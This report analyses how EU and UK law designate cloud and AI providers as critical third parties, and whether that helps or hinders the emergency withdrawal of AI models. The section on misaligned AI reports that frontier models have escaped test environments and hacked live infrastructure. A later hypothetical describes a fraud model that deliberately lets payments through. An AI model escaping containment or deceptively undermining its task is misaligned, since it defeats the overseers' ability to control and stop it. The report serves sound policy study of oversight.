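# Formal designation of AI and cloud providers as critical infrastructure

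## Designation and withdrawal: the basic terms

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a country cannot lose without serious harm, such as its power grid, water supply, telephone networks and banks. The standard American definition dates from the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001. As ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) recounts, the Act covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health and safety. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US nonprofit.)

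A designation is a formal act by which a public authority names a company, service or sector as critical, with legal or administrative consequences. A minister's statement that AI is vital to the nation is not a designation, because it changes nobody's legal position and opens no government programme.

Financial authorities have recently begun to designate technology companies. In November 2025 EU supervisors published a list of 19 suppliers, which Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes as large cloud providers, data centre operators, network companies and makers of specialised financial technology. The UK Treasury named its first four in July 2026. It added five more in November, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

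### What an authority can designate

The EU and UK lists name individual companies, which then come under supervision. Under the UK's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, as amended in 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier to finance as a "critical third party" (CTP) if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can then make rules for the company, demand information from it and give it orders. The Treasury can remove the designation as markets change, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) limits oversight to the resilience of services to UK financial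 firms, so it excludes a cloud provider's work for a hospital or a newspaper.

The EU counterpart is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which calls such a supplier a critical ICT (information and communications technology) third-party provider, or CTPP. Each CTPP has a Lead Overseer, one of the three EU supervisory authorities for finance.

The United States designates critical infrastructure mainly by sector. It recognises 16 sectors, each with a federal Sector Risk Management Agency that coordinates its security. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) says recognition brings an industry help in responding to incidents, cybersecurity software and threat intelligence, often free of charge. ARI wants AI added as its own sector. It also asks Congress to let the executive set security baselines for AI infrastructure, which suggests that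 recognition alone would bring coordination and support but little power to impose requirements.

An authority can also classify particular systems, regardless of who owns them. China's rules on critical information infrastructure do this for networks and systems whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy or public life. The closest equivalent in finance is a definition used for monitoring, which has no legal force. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) calls an AI service critical when its failure could significantly impair a financial institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. The Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, adds that criticality is highly specific to the firm and may change over time. For example,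 the same model could be critical at a bank that uses it to screen every payment but not at one that uses it to draft memos.

The form of designation matters for withdrawal because an order must be addressed to someone. If a company is supervised, the order can go to that company. Recognizing a sector doesn't establish who must do what in an emergency, and classifying a system identifies what to stop but not who must stop it.

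### The layers of AI supply

An AI service depends on several layers, often owned by different companies. The bottom layer consists of data centres and the specialised chips inside them. A cloud platform rents out that computing power over a network. An AI developer trains a model, which runs on the platform, and the top layer is the application that people use. The Financial Stability Board counts five layers because it treats training data separately. Training data matter for building a model, but a customer that wants to stop using one can ignore them.

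Few companies occupy the lower layers. The Board considers the market for specialised chips the most concentrated part of the chain. It also cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which the three largest cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use among UK financial firms. For AI models, the top three made up 44% of the providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022.

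An imaginary bank in London uses AI to screen payments for fraud. Its staff work in an application that sends the details of each suspicious payment to a language model. The bank has no contract with the AI developer that trained the model. It gets access through its cloud provider, which offers the model among many other services and runs it in its own data centre.

If the Treasury designates only the cloud provider, that provider must manage risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. The developer has none of these duties. The CTP regime gives UK regulators no direct supervision of the developer, so if it finds a dangerous flaw in the model, they may learn only what the cloud provider knows. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* does let regulators direct a CTP to do, or refrain from doing, anything they specify. That wording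 seems broad enough to include withdrawing a model from the cloud provider's offering, although the Act refers to services and never mentions AI models. However, other banks may get the same model through a different cloud or directly from the developer, and an order to one cloud provider would not prevent that.

Designating the developer instead would leave the opposite gap. The developer could retire its model at a regulator's request but could do little about a failure in the data centre where the model runs.

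Corporate structure complicates designation because some cloud providers also train AI models. The UK designates legal entities. The law firm HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) quotes a Treasury letter saying that the assessments included identifying "the most relevant entity". The July list accordingly names Google Cloud EMEA Limited and Microsoft Ireland Operations Ltd and does not mention their parent groups. Regulators can demand information from other companies in the group, but their power to give directions applies to the designated entity. Under DORA, by contrast, supervisors deciding whom to designate must consider the services of the whole group and count reliance on a supplier even where it runs through subcontractors. On that wording, an AI developer could qualify as critical in the EU even if every bank reached its models through another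 company's cloud, though the provision was plainly not written for that case.

Arrangements like the imaginary bank's are common. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on a newer Bank of England and FCA survey, and the 53% is a share of the systems that matter most to the firms. In the 2024 survey, firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material. The two figures do not show a trend, because the first is a share of important systems and the second is a share of third-party ones. Together they suggest that most third-party AI did minor work in 2024 and that it now has a part in about half of firms' most important systems.

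### Emergency withdrawal

Emergency withdrawal means stopping the use or supply of an AI system within hours to weeks because someone with the power to stop it judges that continuing is dangerous. The short time span separates it from the routine retirement of old models, which customers can plan for.

A customer can stop using a model without affecting anyone else's use. The London bank could switch off its fraud model tonight and send the alerts to human staff or older software, provided it has kept either. A provider that stops supply cuts off all its customers at once, including those that see no problem and have no fallback. But this works only while the provider controls the running copy. Some developers publish their models' learned parameters, or weights, and customers can then store these open-weight models on their own machines. The Financial Stability Board welcomes such models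 as a way to reduce dependence on single suppliers. Because customers hold their own copies, though, the developer cannot recall a model that proves dangerous, and every holder has to delete it or stop running it.

An authority can also order a provider or its customers to stop. British regulators may forbid a critical third party (CTP) to serve financial firms, or forbid the firms to keep using its services. These bans are disciplinary measures, and regulators can impose them only if they consider that the CTP has broken a requirement. They are therefore poorly suited to a developer that has followed every rule but still released a dangerous model.

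How much to withdraw is a separate choice. The smallest target is a single model version, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The next is a model family, meaning all related releases, such as Claude, and the largest is a provider, such as Anthropic, with everything it sells. Losing one version may disrupt customers little if the previous version is still available and does the job. Withdrawing the family makes sense when the fault may lie in training methods or data that the versions share, but customers must then move to another developer's model and test it on their own work. Withdrawing a provider is hardest when it also runs the cloud, because customers must move their data and ordinary software too. Under DORA's test of substitutability, meaning how readily customers could replace a provider, supervisors must weigh the cost and time of migration and the new risks it may create.

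### Why misaligned AI makes withdrawal matter

A misaligned AI system is one whose objectives, outputs or decisions diverge from what its developers or users intended. The Financial Stability Board counts such systems among the vulnerabilities of finance and acknowledges that methods for finding and correcting them are not well developed. Some misaligned models may therefore go undetected before release. The remaining safeguard is to notice the problem in use and stop the system, which works only if stopping it is still practical.

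Johnson reports that frontier models have already escaped test environments and hacked live internet infrastructure. Some large users knowingly accept the risk. ARI quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Dependence can gradually remove the option to withdraw, without anyone deciding to remove it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour in critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. They argue for safeguards now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. The London bank would reach that point when the last employee who could review fraud alerts by hand retires.

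Misalignment also differs from the emergencies that designation laws were built around. In an outage, the service stops and everyone wants it back. A misaligned system may be running smoothly, and somebody has to decide to turn it off and accept the disruption that follows. The American definition of critical infrastructure refers to "incapacity or destruction", the British test to "failure" or "disruption", and the EU criteria to a large-scale operational failure. These tests measure only the harm from a service stopping, so they omit any harm it causes by continuing to run.

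### Two hypotheses

Designation might make an emergency withdrawal easier, partly because of the information it draws on. EU financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, and supervisors used them to choose the first CTPPs, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In an emergency, the same registers could show which firms depend on a given company. The registers would be less useful for tracing a model, because firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, as the Financial Stability Board points out.

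Better exit planning is another possible benefit, though only part of it comes from designation. DORA requires contracts for services that support a financial firm's critical or important functions to include an exit strategy, a plan for leaving the provider without interrupting essential work. This applies whether or not the provider is a CTPP. Designation adds a Lead Overseer, who checks, among other things, whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere.

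British regulators can also give a critical third party (CTP) a direction that takes effect immediately. If the direction is meant to reduce a threat to financial stability, the company is immune from damages for what it does in good faith to comply, subject to a human rights exception. With that immunity, a provider directed to cut off a model would have less reason to fear being sued by its customers.

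The rival hypothesis is that designation makes withdrawal harder, partly through duties of continuity. DORA's exit strategies include a mandatory transition period during which the provider keeps the service running. This protects a bank leaving an unreliable supplier, but for a developer that wants to shut down a dangerous model immediately, the same clause could amount to a promise to keep it running. The regulation makes no express exception for that case. This duty, too, comes with the contract, whether or not the provider is a CTPP. The UK rules on bans, by contrast, apply only to designated companies. A regulator may impose a ban only if it is satisfied that doing so "will not threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The Treasury designates a company because disruption of its services could threaten that stability or confidence. A total ban is therefore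 hardest to justify against the companies on the list, while a ban on one minor service, which the Act also permits, would meet the condition more easily.

A designated provider may also have political protection. DORA's preamble already calls it "inconceivable" to provide financial services without cloud computing, and officials who have formally listed a company as indispensable may be slow to order its removal. Bankers call this pattern "too big to fail", the belief that a government will not let a company go under because the damage would be too great. It is conjecture that officials would treat a cloud provider or an AI developer the same way, and the statutes do not require them to.

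The last concern is how customers will interpret designation. EU supervisors publish a list of CTPPs and update it every year, and each CTPP must tell its financial customers that it has been designated. A customer might take this as an endorsement and rely on the provider even more. In its letter, which HSF Kramer quotes, the Treasury tried to prevent this by stating that designation implies no judgement on the quality, security or reliability of a service. Customers can still infer from designation that the financial system would struggle without the provider.

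Both hypotheses could be true. Designation could help regulators remove a single model version but discourage them from removing a whole provider. The hypotheses are hard to test against experience because authorities designate companies that customers already find difficult to replace. If a designated provider later proves hard to remove, the dependence that led to its designation may be the whole explanation.

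## How a provider is judged critical

In the EU, a provider must formally be hard to replace before it can be designated. UK law does not mention this condition, although a supplier that banks could replace immediately would be unlikely to meet the Treasury's test. EU supervisors must also apply numerical thresholds before they use their judgement, while the Treasury has no thresholds.

### The EU procedure

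The process starts when financial firms in the EU send registers of their technology contracts to national regulators, who share them with the three European supervisory authorities, as Linklaters' *DORA designating critical ICT third party service providers* explains. The EU has about 22,000 financial firms, according to the preamble to DORA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022).

Article 31 of DORA requires supervisors to consider four criteria: how badly a large-scale failure of the provider would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, whether those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how easily they could replace it. Roughly, a function is critical or important if disrupting it would materially damage a firm's finances, services or legal compliance.

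The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 22.2.2024* (2024), now numbered 2024/1502, turns these criteria into a two-step assessment. The first step is mostly arithmetic, and a supplier must pass every part of it to reach the second.

The first test measures how much of the financial sector relies on a provider. DORA sorts financial firms into categories such as banks, insurers and payment institutions. A provider passes if, in at least one category, the firms that use it for critical or important functions make up at least 10% of all firms and hold at least 10% of total assets. A provider would fail if its customers were hundreds of tiny banks with too small a share of assets, or just two giants that made up too small a share of firms.

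The next criterion is the importance of the supplier's customers. Among banks, these must include one "global systemically important institution" (a bank whose failure could disrupt the world's financial system), three banks from the EU's list of "other" systemically important institutions, or one bank from that list with an importance score above 3,000. Outside banking, they must include one clearing house, securities depository, trading venue or trade repository that the authorities have identified as systemic, or three systemic firms of other kinds. Having systemic banks as customers is not enough on its own, because the regulation requires suppliers to meet all the step-one criteria.

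The last part of step one measures substitutability. A supplier passes if at least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative with the capacity to provide the same service, or if at least 10% would find it "highly difficult" to migrate. The 10% is a share of all firms in the category, including those that have never used the supplier. So a supplier used by 12% of banks passes the migration test among banks only if at least five-sixths of those customers would find it highly difficult to migrate.

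The regulation does not define "highly difficult". Some consultation respondents proposed counting a migration that was impossible, or that would both take a long time (for example, more than 12 months) and cost a lot (for example, 5% or more of a firm's IT budget). The Commission adopted neither figure. Both figures are for an orderly move, which is much easier than an emergency withdrawal. A change of AI model that takes a bank four months might not count as highly difficult, but it would be far too slow if the model is dangerous today. Providers that do not meet the EU test may therefore still be very hard to withdraw in an emergency.

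Step two requires judgement. Supervisors consider how far the important customers depend on one another, whether the service is critical to what they do, whether real alternatives are lacking, and how much the supplier itself depends on shared subcontractors. They also assess "the intensity of the impact of discontinuing" the service and the number of firms affected. This part of the procedure is the closest to planning for a withdrawal, because supervisors have to estimate the damage if a supplier stopped. The estimate could help somebody decide whether to switch off an AI model, but only if it were detailed enough to separate the model from everything else the supplier sells, which the regulation does not require.

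Several of the 41 respondents to the supervisors' consultation thought the 10% threshold was too low and would bring in many companies. The Commission kept it, and supervisors designated 19 companies. This short list is the result of both steps, so it doesn't show how many companies passed the numerical step.

A company that supervisors judge critical receives a preliminary letter and has six weeks to submit a reasoned statement, which can include new information and arguments against designation. Supervisors make the final decision after that period. Article 31 also lets a company that is not on the list apply to join it, and supervisors then have six months to decide.

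### The UK procedure

The British test for critical third parties, in section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act, is much shorter. When the Treasury judges whether losing a supplier could threaten financial stability or confidence, it must consider how material the supplier's services are to essential activities, and how many and what type of financial firms it serves. An activity is essential if the UK economy, financial stability or confidence depends on it.

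HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that the Treasury generally expects to consider a company for designation after a recommendation from the regulators (the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA), though it can do so without one. It then writes to the company, which normally has three months to respond, and consults the regulators. It should decide within another three months. The Treasury designates a company by making regulations, which Parliament neither debates nor approves.

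The Treasury designates a whole company, but its decision letter specifies which of the company's services it considers material. The regulators review those services periodically, and the selection can change. Such a change may be the easiest way for AI models to come under UK oversight. If enough banks began using models through an already designated cloud provider, regulators could treat hosting those models as a material service without waiting for a new designation.

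Removal from the list follows much the same steps as designation. The regulators regularly reassess the listed companies and can recommend that the Treasury remove one. The Treasury asks that company for its views before deciding. Removal may be faster than designation, particularly if all three clearly agree. It ends the special oversight of the company but doesn't require any bank to stop using it.

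Neither procedure is quick enough for an emergency withdrawal. EU supervisors must wait out the six weeks allowed for a reply. The Treasury could move faster than its usual six months, because the Act only requires it to allow a "reasonable period" for representations, but it would still have to consult the regulators and hear from the company. In practice, the authorities will be able to use powers that depend on designation only against companies they designated before the emergency.

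### Who is on the lists

The EU supervisors published their list of 19 critical providers on 18 November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that regulators were worried about an outage at a technology company used by many banks, and the list fits that concern. The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* names the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the data centre operators Colt and Equinix, and software and IT services companies including IBM, SAP and Kyndryl. The list also includes consultancies, such as Accenture and Capgemini, and the data companies Bloomberg and LSEG. According to ESMA, the services range from core infrastructure to business and data services.

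DORA requires a yearly update, but the November 2025 list was still in use when Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) appeared on 3 December 2026. That list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UK's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover the Microsoft and Google companies already mentioned, plus Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The five that followed in November are more specialised. Wraight lists BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3. BlackRock provides an investment management platform called Aladdin to other financial institutions. Form3 handles payments and runs its services on several clouds, so it may cope better with losing a cloud provider than its customers would with losing Form3.

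None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer. Google and Microsoft train AI models, but the government's July 2026 press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, describes the first four designations as cloud services and technology providers. Readers cannot tell from the published names alone whether the services under oversight include any AI model.

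At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the EU's DORA criteria in future. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. They could use the voluntary route in Article 31, although Andries gave no timetable and the officials announced no designation. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise describes a framework that could "eventually" reach specialist AI companies.

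For now, EU supervisors reach AI developers mainly through their customers. In a statement of 31 July 2026, the three authorities set out how financial firms should manage the risks of frontier AI models under DORA. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) advises suppliers to expect closer scrutiny of their cybersecurity, governance and subcontracting as a result. A bank can write demands into its contract with a developer, but it sees only its own use of the model, so it cannot tell how many other banks would lose the same service on the same day.

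In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of British MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, published a report on AI in financial services. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026), the committee recommended that the Treasury use its powers to designate the AI and cloud providers it considers critical to the sector.

So far the government has acted on the cloud half of that recommendation. It has said that it may designate more providers over time, but it has not committed to designating any AI developer. The Committee welcomed the July designations but said the government might need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows. FIN.'s *Government announces first critical third party designations* reports that the Committee's chair has since turned to how the regulators put the regime into practice.

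### Applying the tests to an AI developer

A hypothetical Californian AI developer has a model that screens payments for fraud at European banks. For simplicity, this example assumes the EU has 1,000 banks. Seventy buy access to the model directly, and another 80 get it through a cloud provider. A further 200 don't count because they use the model only to draft memos, which is not a critical or important function. Rival models have spare capacity, so the developer can pass the substitutability test only if enough banks would find it highly difficult to migrate.

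| Step-one test | Threshold | Direct customers only | Direct and cloud customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of banks | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| Share of bank assets | 10% | 9% | 30% |
| Systemic banks | One global, three other, or one other scoring above 3,000 | Two other, both with low scores | Two other and one global |
| Systemic firms outside banking | One exchange, clearing house or similar, or three of other kinds | One stock exchange | One stock exchange |
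| Share of banks that would find it highly difficult to migrate | 10% | 5% | 11% |

The developer fails four of the five tests if supervisors count only its direct customers, but passes all five if they also count the cloud customers. The result therefore depends on whether banks that use the model through a cloud provider legally count as the developer's customers.

There is a good argument that they do, since DORA counts reliance through subcontractors. The preamble to the Delegated Regulation adds that supervisors should assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate. But the formulas count firms "to which ICT services are provided" by the supplier. A developer that only licenses its model to a cloud provider, which runs it on its own machines, could argue that it provides no service to the banks. Supervisors would also need to know that the 80 banks use the model, which depends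 on how thoroughly the registers record the supply chain behind each cloud contract.

Selling through a cloud provider can also help a developer avoid designation. The table assumes that 60 of the 80 cloud customers would find it highly difficult to leave. If the cloud provider offers rival models through the same interface, perhaps only 20 would. Together with the 50 direct customers who would find it highly difficult, they make up 7% of banks, and the developer would not meet the test for designation. The figure would also fall if banks kept a second model tested and ready. Good preparation for withdrawal can therefore keep a developer off the list, or take it off. The developer would then escape direct supervision, but the model would be easier to remove for anyone who might need to.

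If the developer passes step one, supervisors still have to judge what would happen if the model disappeared. They might decide against designation if most banks could use human reviewers instead for a few weeks. If they designated the developer, Article 31 would give it 12 months to set up an EU subsidiary. If it didn't, EU financial firms could no longer use its services.

Suppose that ten UK banks buy the same model directly to screen payments and 15 get it through a cloud provider, and that both groups include some of the country's largest banks. The Treasury would ask whether losing the model could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and would not have to calculate any percentages. The case for designation would be strong if the banks had no other way to screen payments, because they might have to choose between delaying millions of transactions and letting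 them through unchecked. The case would be weak if they could return to older software the same afternoon.

The ten direct customers also bring the developer within the Treasury's power to designate, because section 312L applies to anyone who provides services to "one or more" financial firms. This would be less certain if the developer sold only through the cloud provider, because the section does not mention subcontractors and the developer could argue that its only customer was a technology company. The Treasury could still designate the cloud provider and leave the regulators to deal with the model as one of the cloud provider's services.

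Both systems designate companies, so under either one the developer would stay on the list after replacing the fraud model that prompted its designation with a newer version. This is useful because a model can become obsolete in the time the Treasury normally takes to decide.

### The selection problem

The EU test selects suppliers that are hard to replace, so designated providers would be harder to remove than others even if designation had no effect.

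In a hypothetical group of ten suppliers, customers need a year to leave five and a month to leave the other five. The thresholds lead supervisors to designate the five that are hard to leave, and nothing else changes. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that leaving a designated supplier takes 12 times as long, but low substitutability explains the whole difference.

Statisticians call this confounding by selection. It is built into the EU list, since a supplier can join through the ordinary procedure only if at least 10% of some category of firms would struggle to replace it. The bias is probably present in the UK too, even though section 312L leaves out substitutability, because losing a service is more likely to threaten the financial system when customers have no alternative supplier. There may also be a smaller bias in the other direction, because designated suppliers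 tend to serve the largest banks, which can better afford to prepare for losing a supplier.

A researcher could learn more by following the same supplier before and after designation and measuring how long its customers need to move a typical service. This would control for how hard the supplier was to replace at the start, though new technology or contracts might change that during the study. A researcher could also compare countries, since SAP is on the EU list but not the UK one. But the British authorities may have left SAP off because UK finance depends on it less, which would bring back the selection problem.

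The best comparison would be between suppliers just above and just below a threshold. A company that 11% of banks would struggle to leave is probably much like one that 9% would struggle to leave, except that only the first can be designated. If the first then became noticeably harder to remove, designation would be a plausible cause. Supervisors have the data for this comparison, but the EU list has only 19 companies, so there may be too few near any threshold to give a clear answer.

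## Preparing to leave a critical provider

Most of the preparation EU law requires for leaving a technology supplier does not depend on designation. DORA makes the customer responsible for this preparation, and designation adds duties for the supplier. A bank must plan as carefully for leaving a little-known software company as for leaving Amazon if both support an important function.

### What every customer must prepare

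Suppose the imaginary London bank has a Dublin subsidiary that screens payments for fraud with the same AI model, through the same cloud provider. DORA, a European Union regulation, applies to the subsidiary. Article 28 requires the subsidiary to mark which contracts in its register support critical or important functions, and to tell its supervisor in good time about any new contract it plans for such a function. The supervisor should therefore hear about the fraud system before the subsidiary depends on it.

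Before signing that contract, the subsidiary must assess concentration risk under Article 29. It must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the subsidiary already buys other important services from the same company or a closely connected one. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. The article does not forbid a bank from going ahead, so the subsidiary could note that the cloud provider already runs its customer database and sign anyway.

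Article 30 sets minimum contract terms. The supplier must return the bank's data in an accessible format when the contract ends, and it must help during an incident, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. The bank must also be able to terminate in certain cases, including a serious breach by the supplier and evidence of weak risk management. A dangerous model is not on the list, though the bank could argue that it falls under "circumstances" capable of altering the supplier's performance. In an emergency, the bank can stop sending payments to the model without ending the contract, so it could make that argument later.

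The most demanding duty is to have an exit strategy. The bank must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its clients. It has to identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them, and test the plan "sufficiently".

In a non-binding guide on cloud outsourcing, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) explains how it expects the large banks it supervises to meet these duties. The guide distinguishes business continuity measures, which should keep a service going in the short term, from exit plans, which should secure it in the long term. An emergency withdrawal depends mostly on the continuity measures, because the bank needs a way to screen payments that night but can choose a new supplier later.

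The guide also notes that a cloud provider can technically cut off any customer at any time, in a way that prevents both the bank and other providers from resuming the service. The ECB considers it good practice for banks to prepare for this. Such preparation would also help a bank if a developer withdrew its model overnight.

The ECB recommends that banks test their exit plans with at least an in-depth desktop review, in which staff who understand cloud technology examine the plan on paper. It also advises banks to rehearse the most critical migration steps periodically and to have each plan checked by someone who did not write it. A bank that did only the desktop review would learn whether its plan was coherent, but might not discover practical problems, such as data that takes three weeks to copy.

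### What designation adds

Under Article 30, contracts for critical or important functions must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier, whether or not the supplier is designated. But each national supervisor approaches the supplier through the banks it supervises, while a Lead Overseer examines a designated supplier's services to EU finance as a whole.

The Lead Overseer can demand contracts, audit reports, incident reports and information about subcontractors. Its investigators can examine records, summon the company's representatives and enter its premises. If a company does not comply, the Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a company with annual revenue of €100 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

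These powers suit preparation better than emergencies. The Lead Overseer must wait at least 30 days before it can impose the penalty. Inspections outside the EU require the company's consent, and the local authorities must not object. Both conditions would matter for an AI developer whose engineers and records were in California. In ordinary times, the Lead Overseer could use its powers to find out which banks rely on a model and how they access it.

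At a March 2026 seminar summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a speaker from a large cloud provider said EU oversight was at an early stage. The speaker's priorities for the year included helping supervisors understand the provider's technology.

The UK rules specify in more detail what a designated company must prepare. The Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook requires a critical third party to map the people, technology and suppliers behind each "systemic" service, meaning one whose failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. If a cloud provider's hosting of an AI model were such a service, the map would probably have to include the model's developer. The cloud provider would also have to take reasonable steps to ensure that its essential suppliers gave regulators relevant information. Regulators could therefore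 learn something about a developer that the Treasury had not designated, although they would depend on the cloud provider to obtain it.

The company must also write an incident playbook setting out how it will respond to a serious disruption and communicate with regulators and customers. It must rehearse the playbook with a representative sample of those customers within 12 months of designation, and at least every two years after that. The rules define disruption to include a service "not performing as intended", which covers more than outages. A fraud model that ran smoothly but deliberately let certain payments through could count, if the disruption were serious. A company could therefore rehearse withdrawing a misaligned model, but the rules do not require that scenario.

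A separate rule on termination requires the company to have arrangements for the "effective, orderly and timely" end of any systemic service, for any reason, and for its transfer to someone else where applicable. The company must also be able to return customers' data and other assets. This rule is the clearest support for the idea that designation makes withdrawal easier, because it requires a company to prepare to stop a service that the financial system depends on. Its weakness is that "orderly" does not indicate how fast a company should be able to stop.

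Under the scenario-testing rule, a company must regularly test whether it can continue each systemic service through a severe but plausible disruption, but it could pass every such test without practising a shutdown.

| Preparation | Who does it | Does it depend on designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Register of technology contracts (EU) | Financial firm | No |
| Concentration assessment (EU) | Financial firm | No |
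| Minimum contract terms (EU) | Financial firm and supplier | No |
| Exit strategy (EU) | Financial firm, with the supplier's help under the contract | No |
| Answering the Lead Overseer's requests and accepting inspections (EU) | Supplier | Yes |
| Mapping, incident playbook and scenario tests (UK) | Supplier | Yes |
| Arrangements for ending a service (UK) | Supplier | Yes |

The UK preparations are too new to judge. The first four designated companies have until July 2027 to finish their maps and hold their first playbook exercises, and the five designated later have until November 2027.

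### Could customers really leave?

The best European evidence comes from the contract registers that large banks submit to the ECB. In these registers, each bank records how hard it thinks replacing a supplier would be, but the registers do not grade exit plans. The ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025), which uses data from the end of 2023, reports that banks rated 82% of their critical external outsourcing as difficult or impossible to move to another provider, and 95% of that portion as difficult or impossible to bring back in-house.

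The ECB slides behind those figures, *2024 Outsourcing Register* (2025), show that the 82% is a share of spending. Banks spent 73.7% on services they called difficult to move and 8.6% on services they called impossible to move. They also said they could not take about a third of the latter back in-house, so roughly 3% of spending went on services that banks believed they could neither move nor perform themselves.

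The ECB's *Outsourcing register* (2024) covers 10,427 critical contracts that banks had with external providers at the end of 2022. Banks rated only 5% of these contracts impossible to move, but that 5% made up 12.5% of spending that year, which suggests that banks find their largest contracts hardest to move.

Banks rated their own contracts and may have judged "difficult" differently. Only about half of the spending was on technology, and the rest went on services such as payments and cash handling. The figures also measure the problem before DORA began to apply in January 2025, so they cannot show whether its exit strategies have solved it.

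The registers also show that banks judged 12% of their critical contracts non-compliant with older European outsourcing guidelines at the end of 2022, and the ECB warned that the true figure might be higher. The reported share fell to about 10% a year later. The guidelines cover much more than exit plans, so a contract could fail for other reasons, but about 60% of the non-compliant contracts in the first survey had gone three years without an audit.

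Newer evidence is less precise but supports the same conclusion. In October 2025, two Dutch financial regulators reported on the sector's dependence on technology suppliers. According to GRC Report's *Dutch Regulators Warn That Digital Dependence Is Becoming a Systemic Risk*, they noted that firms had adopted continuity plans and used several suppliers but still found lock-in difficult and costly to avoid. An industry speaker at the Eurofi seminar said that a major incident would be the decisive test of DORA.

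The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that less than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year. The figure covers customers in general, not only banks, and the summary of the decision does not explain how the CMA measured it. The low rate does not necessarily mean that customers are content, because the CMA also found barriers to switching, including incompatible features, staff whose skills do not transfer to another cloud, and the "egress fees" that providers charge for moving data out. Many customers thought that switching would cost more than it was worth.

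Large customers are more likely to use several clouds, but they generally still spend most of their cloud budget with one provider. A bank that uses a second cloud only for its marketing website has nowhere to run its payments if its main provider fails.

Regulators have since reduced some of these costs. In the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), Amazon and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers that switch, for at least 180 days. They also planned direct connections between their data centres. The CMA said the effect on customers' choices remained to be seen, and its board planned to review progress after six months.

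*Towards digital autonomy*, a paper by five Dutch regulators (ACM, AFM, AP, DNB and RDI), points out that the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to facilitate data portability and interoperability. As adopted in 2023, the Act lets a provider require up to two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The Act also bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. Unlike the Lead Overseer's powers, these rules apply even to providers that have not been designated.

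The ordinary timetable for switching is about three months. That would be a great improvement for a bank unhappy with its supplier's prices, but it is too slow for an emergency withdrawal. Cheaper, faster switching helps mainly by making it affordable to set up a second supplier beforehand.

### Replacing an AI model

Moving data between clouds mostly means copying files and getting software to run in a new place. If the move succeeds, the software does what it did before. A new AI model may work differently even if it accepts the same inputs, so the customer has to find out how it behaves.

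*Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026) reports that more than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form. Machado, who sits on the ECB's supervisory board, adds that generative AI often comes from a small number of providers and raises concerns about lock-in and exit strategies.

The Dublin bank could connect to another model in less than an hour if its cloud provider offers rival models through the same interface. But the bank wrote its prompts, the instructions that accompany each payment, by trial and error with the old model. Given the same prompts, the new model may flag every holiday purchase as "unusual for this customer". The bank would have to rewrite the prompts and test them on past payments before trusting the results.

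Fine-tuning, or extra training on a customer's own examples, such as past fraudulent payments, makes the move harder. The bank can reuse its examples with another model, but the changes to the old model's weights are generally useless in a different one. The Data Act would probably not let the bank take those changes with it anyway, because its right to take data away excludes material protected by a provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. The bank would have to repeat the training and check the result.

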